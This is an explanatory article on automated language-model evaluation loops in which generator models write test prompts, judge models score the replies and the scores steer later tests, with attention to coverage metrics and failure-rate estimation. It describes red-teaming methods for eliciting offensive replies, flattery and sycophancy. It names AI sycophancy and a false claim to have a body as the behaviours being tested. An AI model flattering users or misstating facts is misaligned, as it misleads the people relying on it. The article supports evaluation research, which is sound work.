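# Feedback loops between prompt generators and scorers in language model evaluation

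## What is a feedback loop between a prompt generator and a scorer?

A feedback loop between a prompt generator and a scorer is a way of testing language models in which earlier results shape later tests. One program, the generator, writes prompts, the model under test answers them, and another program, the scorer, grades the answers. The generator then uses the grades, sometimes with written reasons attached, to write the next batch of prompts. Language models now do much of the prompt writing and grading, and developers publish the results of such automated tests. For example, Anthropic's 2026 assessment of its model Mythos 5.1 included an "automated behavioral audit" as evidence on alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend).

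The older method uses a fixed test set, a list of prompts that people write before they see any answers and then give to every model. For example, *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) describes a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to tell users what they want to hear. It has 4,950 prompts in 33 topic categories, and in each prompt a user states an opinion and asks the model to agree. A program searches each reply for keywords and patterns, then records 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

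A set like that is easy to rerun and tests every model on the same prompts, but it covers only the behaviors its writers thought of. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from the base model (before the training that turns it into an assistant) through to release. Every base model already deferred to claims that a user put in the prompt. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version that had gone through the later training. A test set made up entirely of opinions that invite agreement would miss this second behavior.

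Suppose a team wants to know whether an assistant, the target model, flatters its users. A second model, the generator, writes a test prompt in which a user pastes in a clumsy poem, mentions being proud of it, and asks for an opinion. The target replies that the poem is masterful. The scorer, which could be a program, a classifier, a person or another language model (a judge model), then judges the exchange using a rubric, the written criteria for what counts as flattery. It gives a score, say 9 out of 10, and perhaps a rationale, its written reason. Here the rationale might be that the reply praises the rhythm, which is uneven, and mentions no weakness. An answer that the scorer marks as showing the behaviour is called a failure, even if the scorer is wrong.

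A model can also write the rubric. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is a software package for this kind of testing, and its built-in behaviours include flattery. For each behaviour, a model writes a scale from 1 to 10 and describes what scores of 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10 mean. The judge model then explains its score and links to the messages that support it.

### One-pass generation

In the simplest arrangement, one-pass generation, the generator writes all the test prompts before any score exists, so there is no feedback loop. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's open-source tool of the same name, released in December 2025, which works this way. A researcher starts it with a configuration file called a seed, which contains a description of the behaviour to test, any example transcripts and the settings.

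In the first of four stages, understanding, a model reads the description and examples and writes an account of what the behaviour is, how it comes about and why it matters. In ideation, a model invents scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt (standing instructions for the target). In rollout, a model converses with the target, playing the user and simulating any software tools the target calls. In judgment, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model, the meta-judge, reads the scores and summaries and writes a report on the whole suite.

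Bloom's main metric is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on delusional sycophancy, where a model plays along with a user's fantastical beliefs. The team generated three suites of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour.

Bloom adapts to the target only within a conversation, where the rollout model bases its next message on the target's last reply. Bloom doesn't feed scores back to the ideation stage, so the result of the first scenario doesn't affect the fiftieth. The evaluation therefore depends on the ideation model generating varied scenarios in a single pass.

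Bloom controls that variety with a setting called diversity. At 0.2, for a suite of 50 tests, the ideation model writes ten distinct scenarios and four altered versions of each. For flattery, the ten scenarios might include the poem, a business plan and a wedding speech, each with versions that change some detail of the request. Meridian Labs' package names its alterations, including "noise", a trivial change such as a different user name, and "emotional pressure". Five scenarios plus both variations of each make 15 tests.

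We usually learn less from an altered version of a scenario than from a new scenario. Gupta and colleagues ran ten base scenarios in five versions each and compared the scores within each group of five. Scenarios with a very high or very low average hardly varied between versions, while those in the middle could score high or low. Extra versions are therefore worth running on borderline scenarios. But if the model reliably flatters the user who shares the clumsy poem, a fifth version that changes the user's name only confirms the earlier results.

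The team also asked the meta-judge, which did not know the setting, to rate how diverse each of six suites was, and its ratings tracked the setting closely. This is some evidence that the setting affects diversity, but a suite that looks varied to a judge model may still leave most of a behaviour untested, so coverage needs to be measured separately.

A bigger difficulty is that different generators write different kinds of scenarios. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 write 100 single-turn scenarios for testing political bias, then repeated this with GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2, running every condition three times. Another model classified the scenarios by topic, question type and political slant. Topics were spread fairly evenly whichever model wrote the scenarios, but question types and political slants were not. Claude and Grok strongly favoured questions asking for the target's opinion,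 while GPT-5 and Kimi favoured questions about policy. Grok wrote many more scenarios with a Democratic slant than any other model, Kimi wrote significantly more with a conservative slant, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral.

Small changes to the set-up also affected the mix of scenarios. Two politically charged example prompts, one from each side, made the scenarios more charged at both ends. Web access, with a suggestion to look at the two parties' own sites, made them overwhelmingly neutral and policy-related. The write-up is inconsistent about reasoning effort. Its main text reports no meaningful effect on the scenarios, but its appendix reports that switching extended thinking off gave an almost perfect balance across the political spectrum.

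No configuration produced a significant number of cultural questions, one of the three types the team was sorting for, and this may be the most telling result. Swapping one generator for another would not have revealed the gap, because all four models had it. Checking only the topics would not have revealed it either, because they were evenly spread.

The model that plays the user matters in the same way. Four models played the user in identical scenarios with ordinary Claude and with a version instructed to grow steadily peppier as a conversation went on. The gap between the two versions was about one point when GPT-5 played the user and about six points with the other three models.

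### Closing the loop

A loop adds one step to all this: the generator sees what happened before it writes again. In outline:

```
archive = empty
repeat for N rounds:
    examples = choose(archive)                  # what goes back
    prompts  = generator(behaviour, examples)   # propose
    for each prompt in prompts:
        answer    = target(prompt)              # run
        score     = scorer(rubric, prompt, answer)
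        rationale = scorer's reason for score   # explain
        add (prompt, answer, score, rationale) to archive   # store
```

The archive stores past tests, which the generator uses to build new ones. It is empty in the first round, so that round is one-pass generation, as is any loop with N set to 1. From the second round on, the `choose` line matters most, because the generator gets information about the target only from what that line selects.

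Past prompts, scores and rationales can all feed back into the generator. A language model shown a list of earlier prompts will tend to write similar ones, but it can also be instructed not to repeat them. If `choose` prefers prompts that scored high for flattery, the next batch will resemble those prompts, so the poem prompt will lead to prompts about a short story and a song. Rationales add the reason for a score, which the generator can apply to prompts that look nothing like the original.

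Bloom's own flattery suite gives an example of how such a reason might help. In the meta-judge's report on 50 conversations with an ordinary Claude model, flattery was most marked when users showed vulnerability or explicitly asked for honest feedback. A generator with that finding in its prompt could move from poetry to someone rehearsing for a job interview. In Bloom, the finding goes to the researcher instead. Gupta and colleagues expect people to try a few sample tests, look at them and revise the seed before a large run, so there is a loop of sorts in which a person relays the feedback.

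A closed loop has drawbacks that one-pass generation avoids. Its rounds have to run in order, whereas Bloom can run all its conversations at once. An error by the scorer affects later prompts as well as the current result. The final set of tests also depends on the target model, so two models that go through the same loop get different tests.

### Two loops from 2022

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used one language model to write test questions for another. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave, in this case to get offensive replies from it. The target was a 280-billion-parameter chatbot based on DeepMind's Gopher model. Gopher was also the generator, and the scorer was a much smaller classifier that estimated the probability that a reply was offensive. The team began with a single pass, in which Gopher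 wrote half a million questions from a short generic prompt, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew offensive replies.

The team then used the scored questions to generate new ones. For each new question, the program put five earlier ones into Gopher's prompt as examples, choosing them with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ is the classifier's score and $T$ was 0.1. At each draw, a question with a score of 0.9 was $e^8$, or about 3,000, times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0.1. The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the first half million and were about as diverse, judging by how much wording the questions shared. The loop ran only once, since all the examples came from the original pool.

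The team also used the scores to update the generator's weights through training. Fine-tuning Gopher on the successful questions gave a similar failure rate to the method with examples, but the questions were less diverse. Reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward, pushed the failure rate above 40% in its most aggressive setting, but 78% of the questions in that setting contained the same word.

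Perez and colleagues had already warned that a biased generator will write more about some topics and groups of people than others. Their main remedy was to generate many questions, in the hope that half a million would include a few on everything. A comparison with human testers suggests that volume is not enough, because people and the model wrote different kinds of questions. Of the questions that paid people had written to provoke a chatbot, 36% were themselves offensive, against 2.3% of the one-pass questions and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning.

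*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes a feedback loop that includes a person. Its tool, AdaTest, tests language systems such as sentiment classifiers and translators. AdaTest puts seven existing tests on a topic into a language model's prompt and asks for more, usually 25 to 150 at a time. It runs the new tests on the system being tested and ranks them so that the most likely failures come first. The person looks only at the top of the list, keeps the tests that are valid and on topic, and sorts them into subtopics. The tests the person keeps can then be used in the next prompt.

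In one session, a participant looked for negative restaurant reviews that a commercial classifier would label positive, and the scores rose quickly. The participant started with a statement that something was not good, which the classifier gave a 0 probability of being positive. A suggested sentence about pizza raised the probability to 0.28, and one about escargot raised it to 0.6. The loop later reached a sentence saying that the speaker did not think the eggs were very good, which the classifier gave a 0.94 probability of being positive.

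Ribeiro and Lundberg saw the danger of such a climb, so the rule that picks the seven examples does not rely on failure scores alone. A high failure score counts most, but the program also adds random noise to the scores, skips any given test with 25% probability so that one early failure with a very high score cannot come first in every prompt, and marks down tests similar to those already picked. It asks for one new test at a time because long lists from a language model tend to converge on a single topic.

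In user studies, ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, in which people write tests from templates. Each session lasted eight minutes. AdaTest did worse in only one of 80 pairings of person and task, by a single test. Among 24 people with no technical background, the gain was about tenfold over an interface in which they typed their own tests. These participants always used the typing interface first, so practice could explain part of the difference. The paper puts a loose upper limit of 2.5 times on the effect of practice.

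It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the feedback. In both control conditions, people saw the target's predictions as they worked, so they had scores to learn from and lacked only a model to write the tests. The studies therefore mostly measure how much a generator helps someone who already has a feedback loop. The Perez comparison isolates feedback better, since the same generator wrote questions with and without earlier results in its prompt. Neither project tries the third route, because a classifier's probability and a person's click come with no written reason.

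### Finding failures and estimating how common they are

Perez and colleagues wanted to find as many and as varied failures as possible. A developer deciding whether to release a model may instead want to know how often it will flatter people in ordinary use. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars have long treated these as separate tasks. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define falsification as the search for any circumstance that makes a system break its safety requirement. Failure probability estimation means estimating how likely such a break is, given a model of how often each circumstance arises.

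For language models, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a paper from Google DeepMind, write the two goals side by side:

$$S=\int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx \qquad\text{and}\qquad X_\lambda=\{x \mid f(x)\ge\lambda\}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $f(x)$ is the score of the target's answer to it (higher is worse), and $p(x)$ is how often the prompt appears in the reference distribution, the prompts that the tests are meant to represent. $S$ is the average score over that distribution, and $X_\lambda$ is the set of failures, the prompts whose score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. $S$ depends on $p(x)$ but $X_\lambda$ does not, so a prompt that one user in ten million would type counts as a failure just as much as one that arrives every minute.

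A loop's raw failure rate can be far higher than the rate in real conversations, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 real conversations ask for an opinion on creative work, and that the target flatters in 40% of those and in 2% of the other 950. That makes 20 and 19 failures, a true rate of 3.9%. Because prompts about creative work fail more often, the loop shifts towards them until they make up 800 of its 1,000 tests. It finds 324 failures, which is useful for studying or fixing the problem, but its raw failure rate of 32.4% is more than eight times too high. Testers can correct for this if they know how much the loop over- or under-represented each kind of prompt, and Corso and colleagues review such methods, known as importance sampling. Few generators that write free text provide that information.

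Estimating the average and finding failures also call for different next tests. Huang and colleagues use a statistical model that can serve both goals. It starts from the results of other models and predicts the target's score on prompts the target has not yet answered, with a margin of uncertainty. To estimate the average, their method picks the prompt that will most reduce the uncertainty of $S$. That choice does not depend on the scores observed so far, so a tester can choose the whole batch in advance. To find failures, the method favors prompts with high predicted scores, with some allowance for prompts whose scores are uncertain. Each new score can change which prompt it picks next, so in this framework only the search for failures needs a feedback loop to choose its tests.

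Even a search designed to find failures can miss many of them. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods for autonomous systems often settle on one failure, for instance the likeliest or the worst, without searching the rest of the space.

Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri, an earlier Anthropic tool, for discovering what a model does, and Bloom for measuring how widespread the behaviour is. Petri can rewind a conversation and try a different approach depending on how the target responds. Using separate tools keeps the search for a behaviour from biasing its measurement, but one-pass generation does not by itself supply a reference distribution. Bloom's ideation model writes scenarios to elicit a behaviour, so an elicitation rate of 0.88 applies to those scenarios, and a different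 ideation model would have written others. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the absolute size of Petri's scores depends on how many of the starting scenarios could plausibly elicit the behaviour, a proportion it calls "largely arbitrary", and that the scores are useful mainly for comparing one model with another.

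## How can one tell how much a set of tests covers?

A tester who says that a suite covers flattery well could mean that its prompts vary, that the failures it found vary, or that it resembles the conversations people have with the target. A suite can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose a generator writes prompts about more than fifty subjects, from poems to business plans, and the target flatters only the users who mention being nervous. The prompts vary widely, but the suite has found one failure in many settings. Another suite might find flattery of nervous users, of experts and of people who ask for harsh criticism. Those failures are varied, but if hardly any real users present themselves as experts, the suite still gives a misleading picture of ordinary use. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the tester states what it is measured against, such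 as a list of topics, a set of causes or a log of real conversations.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses three components of diversity that Stirling drew in 2007 from ecology, economics and the study of science. Variety is the number of kinds in a collection, balance is how evenly the items are spread across the kinds, and disparity is how much the kinds differ. Failures about poems, songs and short stories have the same variety as failures about poems, tax returns and chest pains, but less disparity.

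### Counting kinds of test

The simplest measure sorts tests into cells by topic or type and gives the share of cells that hold anything:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{cells that hold at least one test}}{\text{all cells}}$$

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage for trivia questions meant to make a small Llama 2 model answer wrongly. It sorted the questions into cells by topic, question word and length. Its loop, which rewrites questions already in its archive, filled 97% of the cells, while a baseline that wrote every question from scratch filled 90%. These figures include cells whose question the model answered correctly, so they measure the variety of the prompts. To measure the variety of failures, a tester would count only cells with a question the model got wrong.

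How prompts are assigned to cells also matters. Samvelyan and colleagues pick a cell first and then ask the generator for a prompt that fits it. This avoids a classifier's mistakes, but no classifier checks whether the prompt belongs there.

The share of filled cells doesn't show how evenly failures are spread across them. For example, two hypothetical suites might each hold 100 flattery failures over the same ten topics. One has ten failures per topic, while the other has 91 about poetry and one about each of the other nine topics. Both suites fill every cell and so get 100%, although the second is mostly one discovery and its variations.

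Normalised topic entropy picks up the difference:

$$H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{-\sum_{t} p(t)\log_2 p(t)}{\log_2 |T|}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the share of tests on topic $t$ and $|T|$ is the number of topics. In the even suite, each of the ten topics contributes $0.1\times 3.32$, for a total of 3.32, and dividing by $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ gives 1.0. In the lopsided suite, poetry contributes $0.91\times 0.136=0.124$ and each of the other nine topics contributes $0.01\times 6.64=0.066$. The total is 0.72, and dividing by 3.32 gives about 0.22. Huang and colleagues use this measure and the log-determinant described below to rate the variety of the failures that ProEval finds.

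The score depends on which topics $|T|$ counts. Suppose a suite has 50 failures about poetry and 50 about business plans. If $|T|$ counts only the topics that turned up, the suite scores a perfect 1.0. If it counts all ten topics on the tester's list, the suite scores 0.30. Entropy also doesn't measure variety within a topic, so a suite with ten copies of one prompt on each topic scores 1.0. And it measures evenness only across the labels someone chose. Bloom's political-bias scenarios, for example, were spread evenly across topics but not across question types.

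### Measuring distances between texts

Testers can do without topic labels by measuring how far apart the texts are. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The most common diversity measure of this kind is the mean pairwise distance,

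$$D_{\text{pair}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-e_i^{\top}e_j\right)$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, scaled to length 1. "Attack diversity retention", a measure from Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, is a ratio built on it: the spread of a trained generator's prompts for each behaviour, divided by the spread before training.

A set of tests can have a high average distance between its members and still cover little. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, placed 16 points in a square of side 1. Putting four points on each corner gave an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while a spread that looks more diverse gave 0.71. A loop that maximised average distance could therefore produce copies of a few extreme prompts and leave out everything in between.

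Su and colleagues tested mean pairwise distance and 20 other measures on collections of 10,000 items. In each series they changed only one part of diversity (variety, balance or disparity), then checked whether each measure put the collections in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated points, but on single sentences from Wikipedia its average rank correlation with the right order fell to roughly half, and the team advises against using it. Graph Entropy, which builds a network over the embeddings and summarises its structure, did best overall. No measure responded to only one part of diversity, so one can't tell from a falling score which part has fallen. The ranking of measures also changed with the embedding model, and it may not carry over from single sentences to long test conversations.

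The log-determinant treats the embeddings as edges of a solid and measures how much space it fills:

$$D_{\det}=\frac{1}{n}\log\det(K+\epsilon I),\qquad K_{ij}=e_i^{\top}e_j$$

$K$ is the table of similarities between all pairs of texts, and its determinant is the square of the volume of the solid spanned by the texts' vectors. Two identical texts make that volume zero, so a small constant $\epsilon$ (one millionth in ProEval) keeps the logarithm finite. The value changes with the number of texts, so Huang and colleagues always compare sets of 100.

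This measure can also rise when a set becomes less diverse. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an example with three items in which the third has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.7 to the second. Raising the similarity of the first two from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the determinant from 0.278 to 0.312. With the other two values fixed, the determinant peaks when this similarity is $0.6\times0.7=0.42$. In tests by Su and colleagues, the log-determinant ordered simulated collections perfectly by disparity, with a correlation of 1.00, but the correlation was only 0.24 on real sentences.

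*The Vendi Score* (2022) starts from the same table of similarities and produces a number that is easier to interpret:

$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. A score of 5 means that the set is as diverse as five completely dissimilar texts. Su and colleagues rank the score second, after Graph Entropy, for testers who need one overall figure. But when Mironov and Prokhorenkova moved one of three points further from the other two, the score dropped from 1.941 to 1.916. They checked the commonly used measures against three requirements, including that diversity should rise when items move apart, and none met all three. They constructed two measures that do, but both take too much computation to be practical.

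Self-BLEU works on wording alone. BLEU is a score for how many of a text's short runs of words, usually one to four words long, also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the suite as the references:

$$\text{self-BLEU}(X)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\text{BLEU}\big(x,\;X\setminus\{x\}\big)$$

A lower self-BLEU score means a more varied set of prompts. The score is good for catching near-copies, including those in different cells. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their loop on a 100-cell grid of safety tests with and without a filter that rejects prompts too similar to the ones they came from. Without the filter, more prompts succeeded (99% against 92%), but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the loop reused the same effective prompts across cells. The share of filled cells would not have shown this repetition.

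The two invented suites show how much the choice of measure matters. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that failures on the same topic are exact copies of each other and failures on different topics have nothing in common, not even words.

| Measure | Even suite (10 × 10) | Lopsided suite (91 + 9 × 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of filled cells | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normalised topic entropy | 1.00 | 0.22 |
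| Mean pairwise distance | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Vendi Score | 10.0 | 1.65 |
| Log-determinant | −12.20 | −12.39 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The log-determinant is nearly the same for both suites, since each contains ten distinct texts and 90 repeats. On this measure, 100 identical texts would score −13.6 and 100 unrelated texts would score 0. By Self-BLEU, the lopsided suite is slightly more varied, because its nine lone failures have no copies. Real failures on one topic are not exact copies, so the gaps between the suites' scores would differ in practice, but a team that reports only one of these numbers is still choosing what to count as variety.

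None of these measures shows why a test failed. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with maths solutions in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* They had people judge whether the solutions in each of 80 pairs of correct solutions used the same approach, then compared those labels with word overlap and embedding distance. Light rewording was enough for the measures to rate pairs with the same approach as further apart than pairs with different approaches. In a flattery suite, five rewordings of the poem prompt can likewise look more varied than two prompts that draw flattery for unrelated reasons. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) makes a similar point about safety tests, where distance between embeddings doesn't guarantee a range of styles or risk categories.

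Lee and colleagues instead had a judge model, GPT-5.2, group the solutions by approach and count the groups. The judge matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, while the human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. By this count, a small base model used an average of 2.3 approaches in 16 correct solutions. The average was 1.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 1.5 after training that rewarded varied wording. Testers could sort failures by cause in the same way, though the judge's mistakes would carry over into the count.

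### Estimating what the tests have not found

A suite can also provide a rough estimate of what it missed. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, is the number of kinds seen exactly once, $f_1$, divided by the sample size:

$$\hat M=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

The Good-Turing estimator estimates the missing mass, which is the part of a population that a sample does not cover (Skorski, 2021, *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*). This is the chance that the next draw will be of a kind not yet seen. If many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up at all.

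In the even suite no topic appears exactly once, so the estimate is 0. In the lopsided suite nine do, so it is $9/100=0.09$. The estimate is useful only if an eleventh topic is possible, so suppose the tester names topics as they appear instead of choosing from a closed list. The estimate for the lopsided suite is then a 9% chance that the next failure will be on a new topic, which is a rough figure even under ideal conditions. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error of the estimate at about $0.61/n$, which for 100 samples means a typical error of up to about 0.08.

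The estimate assumes that every draw is independent and comes from the same distribution, as when a generator answers one unchanging prompt again and again. A feedback loop breaks this assumption. Suppose the lopsided suite came from a loop that found ten failures on ten different topics in its first round, then rewrote the poetry one 90 times. After the first round the estimate is $10/10=1$, which suggests that the tests have covered little of the space. After the rewrites it is 0.09, because the extra poetry tests increase the denominator, even though they reveal nothing more about the other topics.

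Software engineers faced this problem earlier in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. *STADS* (2018) treats the search for bugs like an ecologist's search for new species and uses the same estimators. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the assumption behind these estimators holds for fuzzers that ignore feedback and fails for those that use it. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators built for fuzzers without feedback substantially underestimated the chance of a new discovery when feedback steered the inputs. An engineer who relied on them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety they indicated.

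*STADS* found that the bias shrinks as discoveries slow down. This is less reassuring for a loop that writes prompts, because a loop that keeps writing prompts about poetry also makes few discoveries.

One way around the problem is to keep the generator fixed while making the estimate. *NOVA* (2026), which studies systems that generate candidates and retrain on the good ones, applies the estimate to a single batch from the current generator. The result is the chance that the same generator's next output would be new relative to that batch. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) covers searches that choose among several sources, and it keeps a separate estimate for each source. A tester could hold the generator's examples fixed, draw a fresh batch and count the singletons.

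Even then, the estimate covers only what that generator tends to write. If the generator never writes cultural questions, the estimate of what the tests miss could be near zero even though they include no cultural questions. Ecologists correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to finds that were less likely. This method, like importance sampling, needs probabilities that text generators rarely supply.

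### PosteriorBench: comparing samples with a known answer

Checking whether a set of failures matches a model's actual behaviour requires knowing that behaviour, which takes an enormous number of samples when the behaviour is rare. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark, uses a billion responses collected from one small model to grade methods that try to produce a rare behaviour on demand.

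The target they set is the posterior, the model's own distribution over transcripts once everything without the behaviour has gone:

$$p_S(y)=\frac{p(y)\,\mathbf 1[y\in S]}{p(S)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model produces transcript $y$, $S$ is the set of transcripts that show the behaviour, and $p(S)$ is how often the behaviour occurs. If 91% of a model's flattering replies were about poetry, 91% of the posterior would be too. The lopsided suite would then match the posterior better than the even suite, even though the even suite has maximum entropy.

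A method builds a sampler $q$ that shows the behaviour more often than the model does, and $q_S$ is the distribution of the sampler's successes. Two versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, compare it with the posterior:

$$\text{forward KL (coverage)}=\sum_{y\in S}p_S(y)\,\big(\log p_S(y)-\log q_S(y)\big)$$

$$\text{reverse KL (realism)}=\sum_{y\in S}q_S(y)\,\big(\log q_S(y)-\log p_S(y)\big)$$

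Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the sampler's distribution matches the model's. Forward KL grows when the sampler rarely produces things the model really does, and reverse KL grows when it produces things the model would almost never do.

If the 91-and-nine split across the ten topics is the true posterior, a sampler that produces only poetry failures has a reverse KL of 0.09, because everything it writes is typical. Its forward KL is infinite, because it never produces the other nine topics. A sampler that produces all ten topics equally often has a forward KL of about 1.8 and a reverse KL of about 1.9. To stop one missing case from deciding the result, Xun and colleagues cap each response's contribution to forward KL at 50, which would lower the poetry-only sampler's forward KL to about 4.4.

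The team used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They took 20 short prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and generated 50 million responses to each, at most 50 tokens (word pieces) long. They labelled every response for seven behaviours that a text pattern can detect, including profanity, mentions of goblins, stray Chinese characters and sentences of the form "it's not X, it's Y". They then chose 21 pairs of prompt and behaviour as tasks, with behaviours that occur between once in 100,000 responses and once in ten. For each task they held back 250 real examples as references.

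To pass, a sampler must show the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses and use at most twice as much compute per response as the model itself. The team also counted the model runs needed to build each sampler. A sampler that fails the 10% test gets the same score as a stand-in that always gives one canned response, and that score is close to the cap.

No method approximated the posterior well with little compute. Methods that needed little, such as writing a system prompt that encourages the behaviour or adding a steering vector to the model's internal activations, stopped improving after about 100,000 runs, still far from the posterior. Fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behaviour kept improving and caught up with them after about a million runs. But such methods are meant to avoid the search for real examples, which takes about 100,000 responses per example when the behaviour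 has a probability of one in 100,000. With the same compute, five training methods from earlier papers did no better than this fine-tuning baseline, apart from one marginal result in reverse KL.

On one profanity task, fine-tuning took 3.7 million runs and scored 3.1 forward and 4.3 in reverse. The best prompt-selection method took 19,000 runs and scored about 25 in both directions. Steering took 33,000 runs and scored 50.0 forward and 47.3 in reverse. Its sample response was mostly gibberish but contained a swear word.

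The prompt results are directly relevant to generators like those in the previous section, because a language model wrote the candidate system prompts with an adapted version of Bloom's pipeline. Choosing a prompt by its estimated reverse KL worked better than choosing the one that produced the behaviour most often, because the estimate also took into account whether the results were typical of the model. Drawing from a mixture of up to 16 of the top prompts lowered forward KL and left reverse KL about the same, so the mixture covered more of what the model does without becoming less realistic. Even a pool of 131,072 candidate prompts didn't close the gap.

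Xun and colleagues ran a few checks beyond a tiny model and a text pattern. On four tasks with models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, the methods that use little compute again ended up far from the posterior, but fine-tuning needed too much compute to try. They also tested two behaviours that need a judge model to recognise, one of them a false claim to have a physical body, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse on these than on the main benchmark, partly because KL adds up over the tokens of a response, so longer responses give larger values. Xun and colleagues call KL a coarse measure and accept that two samplers with similar scores could differ in how useful their samples are. A method that does badly on average could still work well on a particular behaviour.

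For feedback loops, the benchmark's biggest gap is that every task fixes the user's prompt. It tests how well a method finds the different ways a model can misbehave in answer to one question, while most loops search for the questions that make it misbehave. Xun and colleagues suggest extending $p$ to cover prompts as well as responses, with a model that imitates real users writing the prompts. The same definition would still work, but it would require a trustworthy imitation and a great many samples.

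## How do scores choose the next test?

After each score, a loop can test more prompts like those the target has already failed, which researchers call exploitation, or test subjects with little data so far, which they call exploration. Suppose a tester can run 100 tests for flattery, and the first ten find four failures, all on poems. More poem prompts will probably find more failures and may show which details trigger them. Prompts about tax returns or medical symptoms will probably find fewer, but without them the tester can't learn whether the target flatters people there too.

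The usual model for choosing the next test is the multi-armed bandit, a term from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and each coin played may earn money and also gives information about that machine. In a feedback loop, topics correspond to the machines and failures to the payouts.

### The UCB1 rule

UCB1, a rule that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each topic's failure rate and picks the topic with the highest sum:

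$$\text{UCB}_i=\frac{f_i}{n_i}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of failures in $n_i$ tests on topic $i$, and $N$ is the total number of tests on all topics. The sum is an upper confidence bound, an optimistic guess at how high the topic's true failure rate might be. The bonus shrinks as a topic gets more tests and grows slowly while other topics are tested, so the rule eventually returns to every topic.

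Suppose a loop has found 6 failures in 20 tests on poems and 1 failure in 4 tests on business plans. $N$ is 24, and $2\ln 24$ is 6.36. Poems score $0.30+\sqrt{6.36/20}=0.30+0.56=0.86$. Business plans score $0.25+\sqrt{6.36/4}=0.25+1.26=1.51$, so the next test is about a business plan, even though poems have the higher failure rate. If the target then responds to seven business plans in a row without flattery, that topic's failure rate falls to 1 in 11 and its score to 0.88. The score for poems has by then risen to 0.89, so the loop returns to them.

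UCB1 needs a fixed list of topics and at least one test on each, which for 50 topics would use half of a 100-test budget. It also explores so heavily in short runs that it behaves much like a random choice of topic. After 100 tests spread evenly over ten topics, each topic's bonus is 0.96, which is larger than almost any difference in failure rates. By then, UCB1 would have run about 12 tests on a topic with a 30% failure rate for every 8 on a topic with a 10% rate.

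### ProEval's failure search

UCB1 learns about a topic only by testing it. ProEval, from Huang and colleagues, also predicts how the target will do on individual prompts before running them.

The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prompt an expected score and a variance, which measures how uncertain that expectation is. It needs a starting guess $\mu(x)$ and a kernel $k(x,x')$, a number for how strongly the scores on two prompts should move together. Once the target has answered a first prompt $x_1$ and the scorer has given it $y_1$, the expected score and variance for any other prompt $x$ become

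$$\mu_1(x)=\mu(x)+\frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}\big(y_1-\mu(x_1)\big),\qquad v_1(x)=k(x,x)-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ allows for noise in the scores.

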